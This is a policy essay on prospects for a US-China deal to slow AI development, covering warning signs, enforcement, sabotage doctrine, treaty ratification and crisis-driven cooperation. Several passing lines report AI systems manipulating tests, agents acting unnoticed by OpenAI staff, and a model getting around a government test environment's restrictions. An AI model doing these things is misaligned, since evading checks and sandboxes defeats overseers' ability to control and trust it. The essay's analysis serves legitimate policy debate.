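*The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes that the two governments negotiate the conditions for slowing AI development, rather than its general speed. They would agree on early warning signs, such as AI doing much more of the research on AI, increasingly sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, or a sudden jump in a developer's use of chips. If the signs showed that dangerous abilities were approaching faster than safeguards, specified kinds of development would slow or stop. The Center for American Progress, an American think tank, likewise thinks a deal requires mutual self-interest rather than trust.

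Such a deal is much easier to sign because neither country gives up anything at first, and by the time they have to stop, both should be more afraid of the race. Deciding who has to stop is harder. American developers would probably reach the warning signs first. If only they stopped, China would catch up, but if everyone stopped, China would stay behind. Either way, one government would want to dispute the evidence, and the evidence would often be uncertain enough to dispute. Even with Anthropic's cooperation, METR could say only that the company's models had plausibly crossed a threshold for automated research.

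Wagman accepts that verification can't be perfect and wants to make cheating detectable and its consequences serious enough that governments choose to comply. She used to chair the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, an international body that sets standards against money laundering. Its blacklist puts pressure on countries because banks become wary of dealing with them. But the blacklist has been used on countries like Iran and North Korea, and nobody has tried the method on a country as powerful as the United States or China.

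### Punishing a cheat

If one country broke a deal, the other's simplest response would be to suspend its own obligations. This needs no court or agency, and it deters any government that prefers the deal to a race. Suspending obligations in small steps works better than abandoning the whole agreement over a single violation. For example, if China trained a model above the cap, the United States could allow itself one equally large run.

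Sanctions would be harder to keep up. In 2025 the two countries quickly imposed trade and technology restrictions on each other, then negotiated to remove them because both were suffering. Cutting off chips would hurt China much more than the United States, but the United States can threaten to do so only while it still supplies them. A deal that let China buy or rent some monitored chips would therefore give the United States something to withhold later, which a total embargo would not.

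The most drastic proposal is sabotage. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now of Meta, argue that no great power would let a rival gain total dominance through AI. They expect the threatened power to spy on its rival's project, then secretly interfere with its training runs, then attack its data centers or power plants with cyberweapons, and finally bomb them. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the current situation. To keep it stable, they recommend making the steps of escalation clear and building data centers far from cities.

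If they are right, sabotage would help with the commitment problem, because a country that fell behind could still stop the leader from exploiting its advantage. The spying has begun. According to Xinhua's *China slams U.S. espionage against Chinese enterprises* (2026), the CIA's deputy director has called Chinese AI companies legitimate targets for espionage. The rest of the comparison with nuclear deterrence is much weaker.

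Nuclear deterrence works by threatening to retaliate after an attack, and everyone can tell when a nuclear attack has happened. Sabotage of a rival's AI project would have to come before the danger was obvious, based on guesses about what was happening inside the rival's computers. A government might strike too early and start a war over a harmless project, or wait and strike too late. OpenAI's staff took days to realise what their own agents were doing, so a foreign intelligence service could easily misjudge the danger.

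Sabotage might also achieve little. The Stuxnet computer worm wrecked about a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, and Iran soon replaced them. AI developers keep copies of their models and can move work to other sites, so destroying a project might require repeated attacks. Bombing a data center in Virginia or Inner Mongolia would be an act of war against a nuclear power, so either government might doubt that the other would do it and continue its project. The threat of attack would also encourage both countries to hide and fortify their data centers, which would make inspection harder.

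Threats of sabotage would also make it easier to mistake an accident like the Hugging Face attack for the start of a deliberate campaign. Such threats are a poor way to enforce rules, though fear of sabotage does give both governments a good reason to want them.

### Sixty-seven senators

An American president can ratify a treaty only if two-thirds of the senators present approve it, or 67 if all 100 are present. The Democrats swept the November midterm elections amid a growing backlash against AI data centers, according to Rhodium Group, but a treaty would almost certainly still need many Republican votes. Trump or a later president would also have to negotiate the treaty and send it to the Senate.

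The Senate has approved arms treaties with Moscow when both parties supported them. It approved the 1987 missile treaty by 93 votes to 5 and New START, in 2010, by 71 to 26. In 1999 it rejected the treaty banning all nuclear tests, with only 48 votes in favour. An unrelated crisis can also stop a treaty. President Carter asked the Senate to shelve a 1979 missile agreement after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and a confrontation over Taiwan could stop an AI treaty in the same way.

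There are easier routes than a treaty vote in the Senate. Congress approved the 1972 limits on missile launchers by ordinary majorities in both houses, and President Obama went ahead with the 2015 Iran deal although Congress never approved it. Trump abandoned that deal three years later. But he also withdrew from the 1987 treaty, which the Senate had approved with 93 votes, without asking the Senate, so a treaty doesn't bind a later president very tightly either. A law would be harder to undo because Congress would have to pass another to repeal it, and any serious limit on companies would need a law anyway.

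The new Congress could make AI safer at home while making it harder to reach a deal with China. The Nvidia scandal and the Republican defeat strengthened calls in Washington for tougher measures against China. Lawmakers who want limits on American companies may also want to deny China chips, which would take away the most valuable thing American negotiators could offer.

China's legislature follows the Party leadership, so Xi could get a treaty approved quickly and drop it just as quickly. For now he has reason to keep relations with the United States calm, because the 2027 Party congress is expected to give him a fourth term.

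### Would a disaster change their minds?

There are strong reasons to doubt that the two countries will reach any serious deal. Both leaders have rejected calls to slow down, and their three summits this year produced talks and a warning channel but no limits. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Xi-Trump AI Deal*, considers a sweeping agreement unlikely but sees an opening for narrower cooperation on the worst dangers. Even the successes of arms control look different in Beijing. The Townhall article quotes a Chinese counterpart as saying "That did not end well for the Soviet Union" after hearing how Washington and Moscow had built up nuclear cooperation following the Cuban Missile Crisis.

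More hopeful writers expect fear to bring about a deal where argument hasn't. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, point out that Trump isn't interested in pacing, but Singer thinks China's position may well change as its companies see evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. Smith (2026), in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, argues that China has to be "properly scared". There was already a small warning in August, when Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a British government test environment.

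Past crises have often led to agreements, though usually modest ones at first. Within a year of the Cuban crisis, the superpowers set up a hotline and banned nuclear tests above ground. Limits on their missiles took another nine years. In the meantime, the Soviet Union expanded its arsenal until it caught up, because it was determined not to have to back down again. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, governments agreed in only five months on a convention that required early warning of nuclear accidents but didn't restrict reactors.

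A crisis can also drive governments apart. Covid-19 killed millions of people worldwide, yet the United States and China spent much of the pandemic blaming each other for it. When the World Health Organization's members adopted a pandemic agreement in 2025, the United States was withdrawing from the organisation. In 2023, after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

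An AI disaster would be more likely to produce a deal if it clearly came from a loss of control, frightened both governments and left neither much stronger. If an American model crippled Chinese hospitals, Beijing might suspect an attack and speed up its own AI work. If similar failures hit both countries within a few months, their leaders would have a common problem and less reason to suspect each other. Even then, they could act quickly only if engineers had already tested ways to verify compliance with a limit. The United States and the Soviet Union could ban above-ground nuclear tests in 1963 because each could already detect the other's.
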